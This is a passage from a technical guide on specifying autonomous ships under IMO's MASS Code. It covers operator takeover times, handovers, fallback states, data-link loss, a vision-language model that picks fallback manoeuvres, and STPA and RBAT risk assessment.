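The masters had time to spare on average, but T_MR is a maximum, and a master who needs ten minutes would be too late in an emergency that allows 8.1 minutes. More experienced masters were no faster, so a company cannot shorten T_MR just by hiring them.

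Three minutes is probably too short for an officer called to the *Alder*'s empty bridge. The masters were estimating from memory, and people can think they understand a situation when they do not, as the *Royal Majesty*'s officers did. The masters also had an officer on watch who could brief them. Of the 37 who described their most stressful call, 27 rated the officer's handover effective, but only 18 rated the bridge's alarms and messages effective. An officer called by software has only the alarms and messages. At night, the STCW Convention also does not allow relieving officers to take over the watch until their eyes have adjusted to the dark. For someone asleep, 20 minutes is a more prudent starting point than three.

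An operator already at the controls needs time to take over too. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Shyshova and colleagues on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeovers will last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Twenty seconds is a third of the minute available in the port approach, so treating T_MR as zero for a person at the controls is also slightly optimistic.

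IMO gives no figure for the "ample time" that operators should have under the MASS Code. The Code's requirement that an override give control immediately does not set this time, because an officer may have control of the rudder within a second and still need several minutes to work out which way to turn it.

A specifier can quantify "ample" by requiring T_DL to exceed T_MR by a margin, such as 50 per cent, and measuring T_MR in unannounced drills. If 59 drills in a row finish within the limit, the company can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of responses would too (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048). The drills should include nights, bad weather and officers who were asleep.

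T_MR should also include any time spent asking permission. In Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, the safety researcher Gunhild Sætren says that control requires real authority as well as awareness and time. An officer who must phone the company before stopping the ship will take longer to act than one who may stop it without asking.

### What the NTNU experiment found

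Surveys cannot show how well people perform after taking over. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested this in a simulator at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. According to Veitch's dataset for the experiment, the 32 participants, who were expert navigators and video game players, supervised autonomous ferries from a control centre on land and took preventive action if necessary.

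Each participant faced two critical events. In the first, a "handover", the automation detected the problem and passed control to the participant. In the second, a "takeover", the participant had to detect the problem. The experimenters varied five factors, each with two settings.

| Factor | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigator or gamer | Both had useful skills; neither group did better than the other |
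| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, but had only minor effects on performance |
| Number of ferries | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with less time |
| Decision support system | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

Five factors with two settings each make 2⁵ = 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. Presumably each person worked under a different combination, in which case every row compares 16 people with 16 others. This design is efficient for finding the effect of each factor alone, but less reliable for effects that appear only when two factors combine, because each pair of settings then has only eight people.

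The published results and an earlier version of the paper seem to differ on those combined effects. In the earlier version, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that skill mattered in combination with the number of vessels and with decision support, in the gamers' favour. They also found that monitoring time affected performance in combination with time pressure. This second effect deserves a larger trial, because designers should worry about a bored operator who suddenly has 20 seconds to act.

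The minor effect of monitoring time is weak evidence that operators stay alert. Thirty minutes is roughly how long Bainbridge thought a motivated person could watch a quiet display, but a ship's watch often lasts four hours. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, and by the second event they had just dealt with the first. Because the handover always came first, the experiment cannot cleanly separate the effect of participants having to detect the problem themselves from the effect of practice.

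The results for time, number of ferries and decision support are more useful for a specification. Even the longer window, 60 seconds, only matches the *Alder*'s port approach, so the finding that three ferries are harder than one applies most directly to confined waters. Decision support helped, so if a centre's approval assumes that the operator has it, the centre needs a plan for when it fails, such as moving some of the operator's ships to a colleague.

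### How many ships per operator

Man and Persson, writing about electric ferries, note that remote operators may have to supervise several vessels at once.

IMO sets no maximum number of ships that one person can watch. A remote operations centre needs a separate minimum safe manning document for each ship, and a centre with several ships also needs a master plan for its watches. Every flag state that issued one of those manning documents has to approve the plan. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the original approval. When an emergency alarm sounds for a ship, "dedicated human operators", including the master, should be able to take control of that ship until the emergency is over. An operator watching three ships therefore needs a colleague who can take over the other two if one has an emergency.

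The takeover rule gives a rough limit. In the worst case, all n ships call at the same moment. The operator needs T_MR to understand each ship's situation and then h minutes to resolve it. By the time the operator is ready to act on the last ship, n × T_MR + (n − 1) × h minutes have passed, so the rule becomes:

T_DL > n × T_MR + (n − 1) × h

With T_MR at one minute, h at an invented five minutes and the deadlines from the worked example:

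| | T_DL | Ready to act on a second ship after | Ready to act on a third ship after | Ships per operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 12 minutes | 7 minutes | 13 minutes | Two |
| Busy strait | 5 minutes | 7 minutes | 13 minutes | One |
| Port approach | 1 minute | 7 minutes | 13 minutes | One, with the operator always at its controls |

Average workload overstates how many ships one person can watch, because it ignores overlapping calls. If each ship calls once in ten hours and occupies the operator for six minutes, it takes up 1 per cent of the operator's time, which suggests that one person could look after dozens. But with ten such ships, there is about a 9 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁹) that the operator is already busy with another ship when a call comes. If each ship sails 6,000 hours a year, the ten make 6,000 calls a year, and about 500 would come while the operator was busy.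 With two ships, the figure is about 12 calls out of 1,200.

Those figures are valid only if the ships call independently. Ships on the same route can enter the same fog, and sister ships can receive the same faulty software update, so simultaneous calls will be more common than calculated. The worst-case formula is the safer basis for limiting how many ships one person watches.

The published evidence does not yet support a higher number of ships per person. Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration of one operator supervising several vessels robustly under realistic conditions. The Norwegian chief engineer who oversees three ships from shore is not a clear counterexample, because all three had people on board in mid-2026 and an engine fault often leaves more time to respond than a collision course does.

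The number of ships one person can supervise depends on the scenario, so a centre should not fix it for a whole watch. On the *Alder*'s routes, one navigator could supervise two ships in open water and pass one to a colleague before either enters the strait. The centre then needs enough navigators for the largest number of ships that may be in straits and port approaches at once. It can reduce that number by spacing out arrivals.

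Automation can also give the operator more time to take over by making a cautious move in the meantime. Christensen and colleagues built such a system using a vision-language model, a type of AI that interprets images and text. The model receives a camera image marked with paths that other software has checked for open water, then chooses one path or holds position. The operator can override it at any moment with a joystick. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes almost as well as slower ones, and the system kept the vessel farther from fires than simple geometric rules did. The team also ran the full sequence from alert to handover on the water.

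This could help most in harbours, where deadlines are shortest. But ten seconds is a sixth of the minute available in the port approach, and a camera-only system will not help in fog.

### Handing over control

Passing a ship from one navigator to another creates a risk of its own, because each may think that the other has control. Besides the rules that only one location may have control and that both the ship and the centre must show which, chapter 18 of the Code sets conditions for the transfer itself. According to IMO, a safe transfer requires that:

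- the stations can transfer and synchronise all necessary information
- transfer remains possible during a failure or emergency at the centre
- the ship is never without control during the transfer

IMO leaves the procedure to the applicant. For a transfer from the *Alder*'s remote navigator to the deck officer, it could be:

1. The navigator calls the officer, explains the reason and states how much time is left.
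2. The officer's display loads the same tracks, route, alerts and planned manoeuvres, and the system checks that the two displays agree.
3. The officer sets the engine lever and steering control to match the current orders, so that the ship does not lurch when control changes.
4. The officer describes the situation back to the navigator, including the most dangerous ship nearby, and accepts control.
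5. The ship's own controller switches control in a single step, and both stations show "bridge".
6. The officer makes a small change of heading to confirm that the ship responds. The navigator stays on the line until it does.

The navigator keeps control until step 5, so if nobody completes the transfer, the original operator still has control of the ship. Step 4 takes perhaps half a minute and is the only step that tests whether the officer understands the situation. The masters rated human handovers higher than alarms, which is a reason to keep the conversation even if the displays show all the same information. The conversation counts towards T_MR, so in a fast-developing emergency the officer should be able to skip to step 5.

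A failure at the centre makes it harder to ensure that only one location has control. If the centre loses power, the navigator there cannot release control, so the bridge must be able to take it without the navigator's consent. But if only the display has failed, the navigator's controls may still be sending orders. The ship's controller should therefore keep the only record of who has control and reject orders from anyone else. When the centre recovers, it should have to request control again.

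A routine change of watch ashore needs the same care. Under the Code, remote operators taking over a watch need time to familiarise themselves, as a new master does. A navigator who takes over two ships has two situations to learn, so the overlap between watches should grow with the number of ships.

### A deadline set by software that may be failing

One objection to the takeover rule is that the automation calculates the deadline, T_DL, which the operator needs most when the automation is going wrong. On the *Royal Majesty*, software of this kind would have reported no deadline because it would have wrongly placed the ship safely in the traffic lanes. Similarly, a planner that has not detected a fishing boat will calculate that the officer has enough time to sleep.

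Rødseth and colleagues partly address the problem by distinguishing "constrained" automation, which can calculate the deadline for a person to take over, from "partial" automation, which cannot. But a constrained system with bad data is effectively a partial one, and both the system and the operator may fail to detect this.

To rely less on the live calculation, the designer can work out the deadline, T_DL, in advance for each operating scenario from the hardest object to detect and the highest likely closing speed, then confirm it in trials. The software may shorten the deadline during the voyage, for example when a radar fails, but may never lengthen it. For the *Alder* in waters with fibreglass boats, the officer would plan on six minutes even when the screen shows no objects.

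A failed computer must not leave an old deadline on display. The software should update its estimate every few seconds, and a separate unit with its own power supply should sound an alarm if an update does not arrive. The same unit could check the ship's position and nearest radar contact against sources that the planner does not use.

These measures catch a computer that has stopped and many kinds of bad data, but not an error that affects every source on board or that no sensor can detect. Such an error triggers no alert, so T_MR never starts and the rule gives no protection. The company then has to keep a person on lookout or show that the error is rare enough to accept.

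Even a correct deadline can pass before anyone is ready, because an officer may fall on the stairs or a data link may fail during a handover. In the design that Rødseth and colleagues describe, the software keeps control of the ship while it waits for the operator. If T_DL runs out first, it puts the ship into a minimum risk condition, such as stopping and holding position until someone takes over.

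## Fallback states: what the ship does when neither automation nor operator can continue as planned

Stopping to wait for help is one example of what IMO calls a fallback state. Whether it is a good one depends on where the ship is. A specification also has to distinguish "fallback state" from three related terms in the MASS Code.

### One failure, four terms

| Term | Meaning under the Code |
|---|---|
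| Degraded state | A deviation in the ship's normal operation or condition that could lead to a fallback state; the ship is still within its envelope |
| Fallback state | A predefined state that the ship enters when it cannot stay within its envelope |
| Contingency plan | Predefined actions for a ship that has left its envelope and gone beyond its fallback states as well |
| Unsafe state | Operation outside the envelope but not in a fallback state, or beyond the system's capabilities, that could directly cause an accident if nobody corrects it |

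The *Alder* could go through all four in one night. Suppose it is three miles off a coast, the wind is blowing towards the shore, and its engine has two cooling-water pumps.

| Time | What happens | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The running pump fails and the standby pump starts | Degraded state |
| 02:30 | The second pump fails too, but its pressure sensor sticks at a normal reading, and the ship continues at 12 knots | Unsafe state |
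| 02:33 | A temperature alarm reveals the fault; the officer heads out to sea at five knots for ten minutes, then stops | Fallback state |
| 03:40 | The ship has drifted back to two miles from the shore and the engineers have not restored cooling; the officer calls a tug and prepares to anchor | Contingency plan |

In this case, the unsafe state came second rather than last. It can begin whenever the ship has left its envelope and no fallback has started. Here it lasted three minutes, during which the ship travelled 0.6 nautical miles. A specification should limit the time in this state and test that limit with a stuck sensor as well as a failed pump.

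The fallback also needs a limit, such as the two miles here, because otherwise nobody knows when to start the contingency plan. The IMO record attached to the ship's certificate has a column for that limit, headed "Conditions of activation", but none for the conditions for leaving a fallback state, so the applicant has to put those in the column for the fallback response.

### Two meanings of "fallback state"

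Paragraph 9.6.2 of the Code uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps operating at reduced performance after a failure. However, if a single system leaves its design domain while the ship stays within its envelope, paragraph 8.3.3 classes this as a degraded state rather than a fallback state.

The difference matters when fog blocks the view of the *Alder*'s cameras. The ship is then in a degraded state under paragraph 8.3.3, but paragraph 9.6.2, read literally, would make this a fallback state, which the system would have to announce to the crew and the remote operators. Frequent announcements of this kind would teach people to ignore the important ones.

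Paragraph 8.3.3 is the better guide because it agrees with the Code's formal definitions and with the form for the ship's record, which limits fallback entries to the ship as a whole, "not individual functions or systems". The definition of an unsafe state has a similar flaw, since it refers to a system leaving "its" operational envelope when only the ship has one. A specifier can avoid both problems by using "reduced performance" for systems and "fallback state" only for the ship.

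### Why a ship has no universal safe stop

Even on the road, stopping may be dangerous. *Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that a car's "minimal risk condition" is the least risky state available at the time, which may not be a safe one. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) describes how a remotely driven car that brakes after losing its connection can cause a rear-end collision.

A ship has the same problem in a traffic lane. Another ship a mile behind the *Alder* at 15 knots catches up in 20 minutes if the *Alder* is doing 12 knots, in six minutes if the *Alder* slows to five, and in four if the *Alder* stops. A stopped ship also drifts with wind and current, and loses steering because little water flows over the rudder. Under COLREG it is still "under way" unless it is anchored, moored or aground, so it may have to give way to others.

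IMO's standard is nevertheless stricter than the one for cars. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* cites work by Stolte and colleagues, in which a minimal risk condition may exceed the accepted level of risk. Under the MASS Code, a fallback state should not result in an intolerable risk. The envelope should therefore exclude any place or weather in which the ship has no acceptable fallback. For the *Alder*, this could rule out sailing close to a lee shore in a storm, even when all its systems are working.

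### Choosing a fallback

| Option | What it needs | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and drift | Room downwind | Deep, empty water in light wind | Near a lee shore or in a traffic lane |
| Hold position | Thrusters or tugs, position data, steady power | Sheltered water with little current | Strong wind, or a blackout on a ship without tugs |
| Anchor | Shallow water, a firm seabed, low speed | Sheltered coastal water | Deep water, storms, traffic lanes, above cables or pipelines |
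| Slow down on course | Engine, steering, some means of detecting other ships | Traffic lanes; short interruptions at sea | When the danger is ahead |
| Head for open water | Engine, steering, a checked route out | Near a coast with little traffic | When the route crosses heavy traffic |

Water depth and the ship's speed both limit anchoring. If the *Alder* has 275 metres of chain on each anchor and needs to let out five times the depth, it can anchor in no more than 55 metres of water. The chain and anchor also have to absorb the ship's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of its speed, so a ship drifting at four knots has 16 times as much as it would at one knot.

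The best choice for each of the *Alder*'s five scenarios also depends on what has gone wrong.

| Scenario | What takes the ship out of its envelope | First choice | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | The planner finds no safe turn and the officer on call does not come | Stop and drift | Slow down on course, if the engine will not reverse |
| Busy strait | Both radars fail in fog | Slow down on course, sound fog signals, ask the shore traffic service for guidance | Leave the lane and anchor |
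| Port approach | The engine stops in the channel | Hold position with the tugs | Anchor |
| Engine fault | The engine is overheating near a lee shore | Head for open water while it still runs, then drift | Anchor, if the water is shallow enough |
| Lost data link | The officer on call does not answer either | Slow down on course | Stop and drift |

Stopping by default would be right in only one of the five scenarios. In the strait, the ship would not need a fallback if only the navigation software failed, because the officer is already on the bridge and can navigate.

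### What a fallback requires of the equipment

The system that has just failed should not have to carry out the fallback. Sources on road vehicles disagree about who or what should perform the final manoeuvre. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* lists standards that assign the manoeuvre to the user or the driving automation, and one researcher, Ackermann, who uses a separate system. A separate controller suits the *Alder* best. It would have its own power supply and position receiver, and the master would load an approved track into it for each leg of the voyage.

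How much electrical energy the ship needs depends on the fallback state the designer chooses. If the *Alder*'s radar, radios, lights and computers draw 20 kilowatts, running them for 18 hours while adrift takes 360 kilowatt-hours. A 400-kilowatt thruster holding the ship in place would use more than that in an hour, so a battery that is ample for drifting may be far too small for holding position.

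**Anchors and towing.** Crews normally secure anchors at sea with stoppers and lashings that someone must remove by hand. Either the remote release that IMO requires must also open these, or the crew must remove them before the ship reaches coastal waters. The release should have an interlock that prevents it from dropping the anchor at full speed or over a charted pipeline. IMO applies the SOLAS emergency towing arrangements to every ship under the Code, with remote or autonomous activation where they can't otherwise be deployed quickly. An uncrewed ship needs this because nobody is aboard to take a tug's line.

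A stopped ship often turns side-on to the waves and rolls heavily, so the stability monitoring system has to keep working during a fallback. IMO also expects this.

**Notice to operators.** The system should alert the crew and remote operators when it detects that the ship needs to enter a fallback state, when the ship enters one, and when the ship has left its operating envelope but cannot enter one. The last alert is the most urgent because the ship is then unsafe. To warn nearby ships, the *Alder*'s controller should automatically switch on the lights for a vessel that cannot manoeuvre and change the ship's AIS status.

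The entry and exit conditions for fallback states must be testable, and the test plan has to cover those states, system failures and unexpected inputs. The IMO allows simulation, but not as a replacement for full-scale testing. One good test would be to stop the *Alder* in 30 metres of water, cut the main power and release the anchor from the remote centre. Another would be to restore a failed sensor for ten seconds and check that the ship does not leave its fallback state too early.

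### Losing the data link, step by step

Chapter 17 of the Code covers the connection between ship and shore. IMO requires the connection to keep its capacity after any single failure, and the applicant must set requirements for it in each voyage phase and mode of operation. The connection must be monitored against those requirements, and the ship must enter a fallback state when necessary. If capacity falls, the most important data take priority. IMO gives no figures for delay, bandwidth or the length of an interruption.

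Two satellite terminals on the same network protect against a broken antenna, but they don't meet the single-failure rule because a network failure disables both. *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (Marine Link, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a global Starlink outage in August 2025 that left two dozen uncrewed US Navy vessels adrift off California for almost an hour. In tests that April, the network had also struggled to carry the data for several vehicles at once. The *Alder*'s backup should therefore use another network and have enough capacity for camera video, which the remote navigator needs to recognise other ships' lights. If the backup can carry only alarms and positions, the deck officer has to come to the bridge when the main link fails.

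The ship and the control centre can detect a lost link by sending each other a short message every second and treating the link as lost after five missing replies. Both must check because the link may fail in only one direction. They should also measure delay. A steering order that arrives ten seconds late may be worse than none, so the ship should reject old orders.

**Waiting.** If the ship slowed down for every brief interruption, it would become a hazard to others, but while it waits nobody is supervising. An encounter that the software cannot resolve might begin at the moment the link fails, so by the takeover rule:

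waiting period + T_MR < T_DL

In waters with small boats, the *Alder*'s response deadline is six minutes. If drills show that an officer who is awake may need four minutes, the system must call within two. Calling early costs little, so the sequence could be:

| Time since the last message | What happens on the *Alder* |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | The system declares the main link lost and tries the backup |
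| 15 seconds | The backup has failed too, and the system calls the deck officer |
| 4 minutes 15 seconds at the latest | The officer is on the bridge and supervising |
| 5 minutes | If no officer has confirmed, the ship enters its fallback state |

If the officer arrives, the *Alder* is only in a degraded state, because its envelope includes a mode for autonomous navigation without the link. If nobody comes, it slows to five knots on its approved course. In an encounter with a closing speed of 30 knots, this reduces the closing speed to 23 knots and extends the time for a takeover from 12 minutes to almost 16.

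Continuing under software control assumes the software is fit to take over at that moment. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical crewless ship that loses its link just before the remote operator can avoid a collision. The ship switches to autonomous operation, does not follow COLREG, and kills several people on the other vessel. The paper mentions salt on the cameras as a foreseeable condition. A ship under remote control should therefore continuously check whether its software could take over, and alert the operator immediately if it could not.

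**Recovering.** A connection that returns for a few seconds may fail again, so the *Alder* might require ten minutes of stable contact before the centre can request control. The system should delete any orders left over from before the failure. The remote navigator then needs a record of what the ship did while contact was lost, and time to study the traffic. The Code does not specify whether a person or the software ends a fallback. *Automated vehicles* quotes the EU's rule for fully automated vehicles, which requires self-checks, a human operator or both to confirm that the cause has gone. The paper finds the rest of the recovery procedure largely unspecified. For the *Alder*, a person should confirm, because leaving a fallback state is seldom urgent.

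A hijacked link needs different treatment because it may appear to work normally. IMO requires a separate mechanism to isolate the remote centre if an intruder compromises it. The ship then enters a fallback state, or control passes to another place, which may be its own bridge. Communication with the centre resumes only after someone has verified that it is secure.

### Letting a vision-language model choose the manoeuvre

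A fixed table of fallbacks cannot cover every situation. One alternative, tested by Christensen and colleagues, is to let a vision-language model choose the fallback. The model chose once per alert, either holding position or taking one of up to 15 short, straight paths. If it chose a path, the vessel moved at one knot until the alert cleared or the operator took over. The vessel also held position if the model timed out, gave an invalid answer or had no paths to choose from.

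The 40 test scenes came from a small research vessel's camera in a sheltered harbour. Ten showed a diver's flag, ten a person in the water, ten a fire, and ten a sign such as "keep out". The team used AI to add the fires and signs to real images. At least 11 people judged each scene, marking every acceptable choice and the best one. A choice counted as acceptable if at least 60 per cent of the judges accepted it, and up to three choices per scene could count as best.

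| Method | Acceptable choice | One of the best choices | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 68% | 48% | 16 seconds |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 60% | 40% | 7 seconds |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | None |
| Always take the path farthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | None |

The GPT-5 figures are based on the majority of three answers. They are imprecise because there were only 40 scenes. The 95 per cent interval is 52 to 80 per cent for the 68 per cent figure, and 31 to 60 per cent for always holding position. The models recognised fires well but often missed diver's flags and distant swimmers or mistook them for buoys. They were better at describing a sensible response than at picking the right path. In simulations of the fire scenes, the chosen path left the vessel an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire after a minute, but almost a metre closer in the worst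 case.

In the five runs on the water, a person triggered each alert by hand, and the slower model used there took about 30 seconds. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably choose better. The system's other limits have little to do with the model: it had one forward camera, could not revise its choice, and was designed for a vessel starting from rest. At 12 knots, the *Alder* travels about 100 metres in 16 seconds.

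The team worked from a 2024 draft of the Code, and its system acts when the vessel leaves a design domain. Under the adopted text, leaving the domain is often only a degraded state, so the manoeuvre would serve to gain time before a fallback. As tested, the system also needs an internet connection, because the models ran on their providers' servers. If the data link fails, the vessel can only hold position. The team suggests running smaller models on board.

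### Do more fallbacks make the ship safer?

Depending on the risk assessment, IMO expects more than one independent fallback state to be available at any time in normal operation. One objection is that each added state makes the ship more complicated. With n fallback states plus normal operation, there are n(n + 1) possible transitions. Two fallback states give six transitions to design and test, and five give 30. Across five scenarios, those 30 transitions become up to 150 cases, and the software could select the wrong state in any of them.

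A second objection is that the fallbacks may all fail together. Suppose each one fails one time in 100 when needed, and that one time in 1,000 a shared cause, such as a blackout, disables all of them. The chance that none works is then:

- about 1.1 per cent with one fallback
- 0.11 per cent with two
- 0.10 per cent with three

Adding a second fallback makes the ship ten times safer in this respect, and adding a third makes almost no further difference. Both objections are therefore sound against a long list of similar fallbacks, but they don't show that one is enough. The second fallback is useful only if it still works when the first does not. Slowing down on course and heading for open water both need the engine, so neither is a backup for the other if the engine stops.

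Outside port, the *Alder* could manage with three fallback states: proceed slowly along a track the master has approved, stop and drift, or anchor. The approved track can lead onward or out to sea, so it combines two of the options above. A blackout rules out following the track, but the ship can still drift, and can anchor if the anchor release has its own power. Deep water rules out anchoring but usually leaves room to drift. In deep water close to a lee shore, no fallback is acceptable after a blackout, so the operating envelope must exclude those waters.

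One cause can also affect a whole fleet. During the Starlink outage, the Navy's vessels all lost contact at once, and no shore team could have dealt with two dozen ships one by one. If a fallback is safe only until someone ashore responds, it should stay safe long enough for the centre to reach the last ship in the queue.

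## Deciding and testing the balance in each scenario

The applicant first sets out who does what, how quickly people can take over and where the ship goes if they don't. The Administration then has to decide whether this arrangement is safe enough. The MASS Code's standard is "a level of safety expected of a conventional ship".

### Which conventional ship, and measured how

IMO does not specify a reference ship or a measure. The applicant has to agree on evaluation criteria with the Administration. The Code defines "intolerable risk" as a risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which gives them no figure to start from.

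The word "expected" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the safety that the rules require of a crewed ship or the safety that crewed ships actually achieve. The *Dali* was a conventional ship, but few people would accept its recovery from a blackout as a standard. A well-run ship that follows the rules is the better reference.

The world fleet's average accident rate would be an easy target for a new ship like the *Alder* to meet, because the fleet includes old ships in poor condition. New container ships of the same size on similar coastal routes make a fairer comparison, but there are few of them and they have few accidents.

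The choice of measure can also bias the result. Accidents per mile make ocean-crossing ships look safer, since most of their miles are in empty water. If the measure is total deaths, uncrewed ships could look safer because they have no crew to lose, even if they run down more fishing boats. The specifier should therefore count harm to people on other vessels separately. The Code's paragraph on the purpose of the risk assessment mentions people on board, the environment and the ship, but not people on other vessels, although the Code's definition of a hazard covers human life in general.

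Before the Code existed, the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) pointed out that flag states might interpret equivalence differently and so create different levels of safety. That can still happen, and an owner may discover the difference when changing flag, because the ship's certificate then lapses and the new Administration has to assess the ship for itself.

Accident records can settle less than one might hope. Suppose that ships like the *Alder* have one serious collision per 100 ship-years, an invented figure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated ships do no worse, their owners would need this much experience without a single collision:

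−ln(0.05) / 0.01 = 300 ship-years

Ten ships would take 30 years to collect the required 300 ship-years of records, and one collision in that time would raise the requirement to about 474 ship-years. Treating each operating scenario separately would take longer and would require a record of how many hours ships spend in each. Records can reveal a very dangerous design sooner, because at ten times the assumed collision rate the same ten ships would average one collision a year. But records can't show that a new ship is equivalent before it is due for approval, so the applicant has to rely mainly on analysis and tests. In a footnote, IMO refers applicants to several methods of analysis, including STPA and RBAT.

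### STPA: what could be wrong with an order to turn

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control, so an accident can happen even if every component works as designed. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, summarise its four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives orders to what, and what information comes back.
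3. Identify the orders that would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe order could come about.

When the *Alder* is in the open sea, the main loss to prevent is a collision. The master approves the voyage plan, the remote navigator supervises the planner, and the planner sends orders to the rudder. Radar, cameras and compass provide feedback. The table covers a single order, "turn to starboard", for when the *Alder* has to give way.

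| Problem with the order | On the *Alder* | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The planner orders no turn | Call the navigator at once if the planner finds no safe turn; check its list of ships against the raw radar |
| Given when unsafe | The turn leads towards a shoal or a third ship | Check the whole turn against the chart and every tracked object first |
| Too late | The other ship is already close | Begin the turn at least 12 minutes before the closest approach, or alert the navigator |
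| Ended too soon | The ship turns back across the other's path | Hold the new course until the other ship is clear |
| Not carried out | The rudder is obeying a different controller | Alert within ten seconds if the ship does not respond |

The *Manawanui*'s crew met the problem in the last row, when the thrusters were still following the autopilot.

In step four, the analyst looks for reasons why the planner might order no turn. One possibility is that the remote navigator opens the manual steering page to prepare for a trawler ahead. The planner treats this as a takeover and stops avoiding ships, while the navigator believes that the planner is still steering. No component has broken, so an analyst who checked how each one might fail could easily miss the problem. The planner is therefore required to keep avoiding ships until the ship's controller confirms that someone else has control.

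The same analysis should cover the navigator's orders, because an override can also be missing, late or wrong. For example, the navigator might cancel a correct turn because the camera shows nothing. The screen should therefore show the radar echo that prompted the turn.

Neurohr and colleagues cite a review in which STPA was the only method that researchers had applied with explicit attention to communication between ship and remote centre. This is a good reason to use STPA for a ship like the *Alder*, though the review shows only what researchers had tried. But an analyst using STPA can examine only the connections that someone has drawn, and a diagram of the *Dali*'s fuel system as designed would not have shown the crew using the flushing pump. STPA also doesn't measure how much risk remains once the ship meets the requirements it produces.

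### RBAT: how much credit a supervisor earns

EMSA commissioned DNV to develop the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which is meant to show whether a new use of automation is at least as safe as conventional shipping. In 2023, the EU's draft *Union submission to the 107th session* proposed RBAT to IMO as a way to assess equivalence. The adopted Code makes using RBAT optional.

Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues (2025), in *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description*, divide the work into 19 steps. The risk level depends on three ratings:

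- how severe the worst credible outcome would be
- how often the ship is exposed to conditions that make it possible, such as nearby traffic
- how effective the defences are

They leave out the probability of the initial failure because nobody can reliably estimate how often a hidden design error in software will cause trouble. An earlier report, *RBAT Part 3* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker, 2024), lists this omission as one of the method's strengths.

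The ratings can produce results a designer would not guess. In one example, a five-knot speed limit in harbour reduces the expected harm from hitting another ship to serious injuries, but hitting a small craft could still kill several people. Small craft are less common there than ships, but radar may not detect them, so fewer defences work. The remaining risk may therefore be higher from a kayak than from a ship.

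Defences earn credit as follows:

| Defences that work against the failure | Effectiveness |
|---|---|
| None, or very limited | Low |
| The system detects and recovers from many of its own faults | Moderate |
| The same, plus one independent measure | Medium |
| The same, plus two independent measures | High |
| The same, plus three independent measures | Very high |
| The same, plus four independent measures | Extremely high |

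If the system cannot detect its own faults, independent measures earn one level less.

Kvinnesland and colleagues apply this to voyage planning. In their example, the navigation software has no valid voyage plan, and the ship could run aground on an arbitrary course. There are four possible defences:

1. The software recognises that the plan is invalid and holds position.
2. A grounding and collision avoidance system prompts the ship to turn or hold position.
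3. An operator ashore notices the danger on the camera, radar or chart.
4. The electronic chart sounds a grounding alarm, and the operator stops or turns the ship.

The software's self-check, the avoidance system and the operator's observation count as safeguards in this example, which makes the effectiveness "high" and the remaining risk "medium". The chart alarm does not count because a single fault could disable both it and the avoidance system. Emergency controls such as a backup joystick do not count either, because the ship still steers properly and the difficulty is noticing that it is going the wrong way.

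The credit for the operator depends on the kind of supervision. An active supervisor watches continuously, while a passive one waits for an alert. If the operator in the example were passive, observation of the camera and radar would no longer count, and the effectiveness would drop to "medium". One person can take part in several defences, but the analyst may count only as many as there are independent ways of detecting the problem. By this rule, the *Royal Majesty*'s hourly position plots would have received no credit because they came from the faulty GPS receiver, but the lookouts' reports could have received some.

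The analyst, however, asks whether the operator could perceive the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out, and then either counts the operator as a full defence or leaves the operator out entirely. An operator in the fourth hour of a quiet watch therefore counts as much as one in the first. Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend a more detailed study of human reliability in doubtful cases, though results from tests with planted faults would be better still.

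They also offer a practical way to choose the conventional ship for comparison. For the many scenarios that end up with a medium risk, the analyst imagines the same unsafe condition on a ship with a normal crew. If the two cases are equivalent, the risk may be acceptable. For the *Alder*'s engine fault, this means comparing an engineer who is already in the engine room with one who has to wake up and get there. Some risks, such as an intruder taking over the remote controls, have no counterpart on a conventional ship, so the applicant and the Administration have to agree on an absolute limit.

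### A calculation for the open sea

A rough calculation, even with invented figures, can show how much each defence contributes, which a count of defences cannot. Suppose the *Alder*'s navigation software can fail in two ways. In a flagged failure, it detects the problem and requests help. In a silent failure, it keeps running without signalling a problem.

Flagged failures occur 0.01 times per hour. A person fails to take over in time in one case in 100, and the fallback then fails in one case in ten:

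0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per hour

Silent failures are 100 times rarer, but people miss half of them:

0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005 per hour

The calculation for silent failures includes no factor for the fallback because these failures don't trigger it. They therefore account for five-sixths of the total, which is 0.00006 per hour, or 60 per million hours. The next table shows how various changes affect the total.

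| | Flagged, per million hours | Silent, per million hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| People fail to take over half as often | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| An independent check cuts missed silent failures to one in ten | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Upgrade makes flagged failures ten times rarer; people perform as before | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| Same upgrade; people fail to take over in one case in ten and miss 80 per cent of silent failures | 10 | 80 | 90 |

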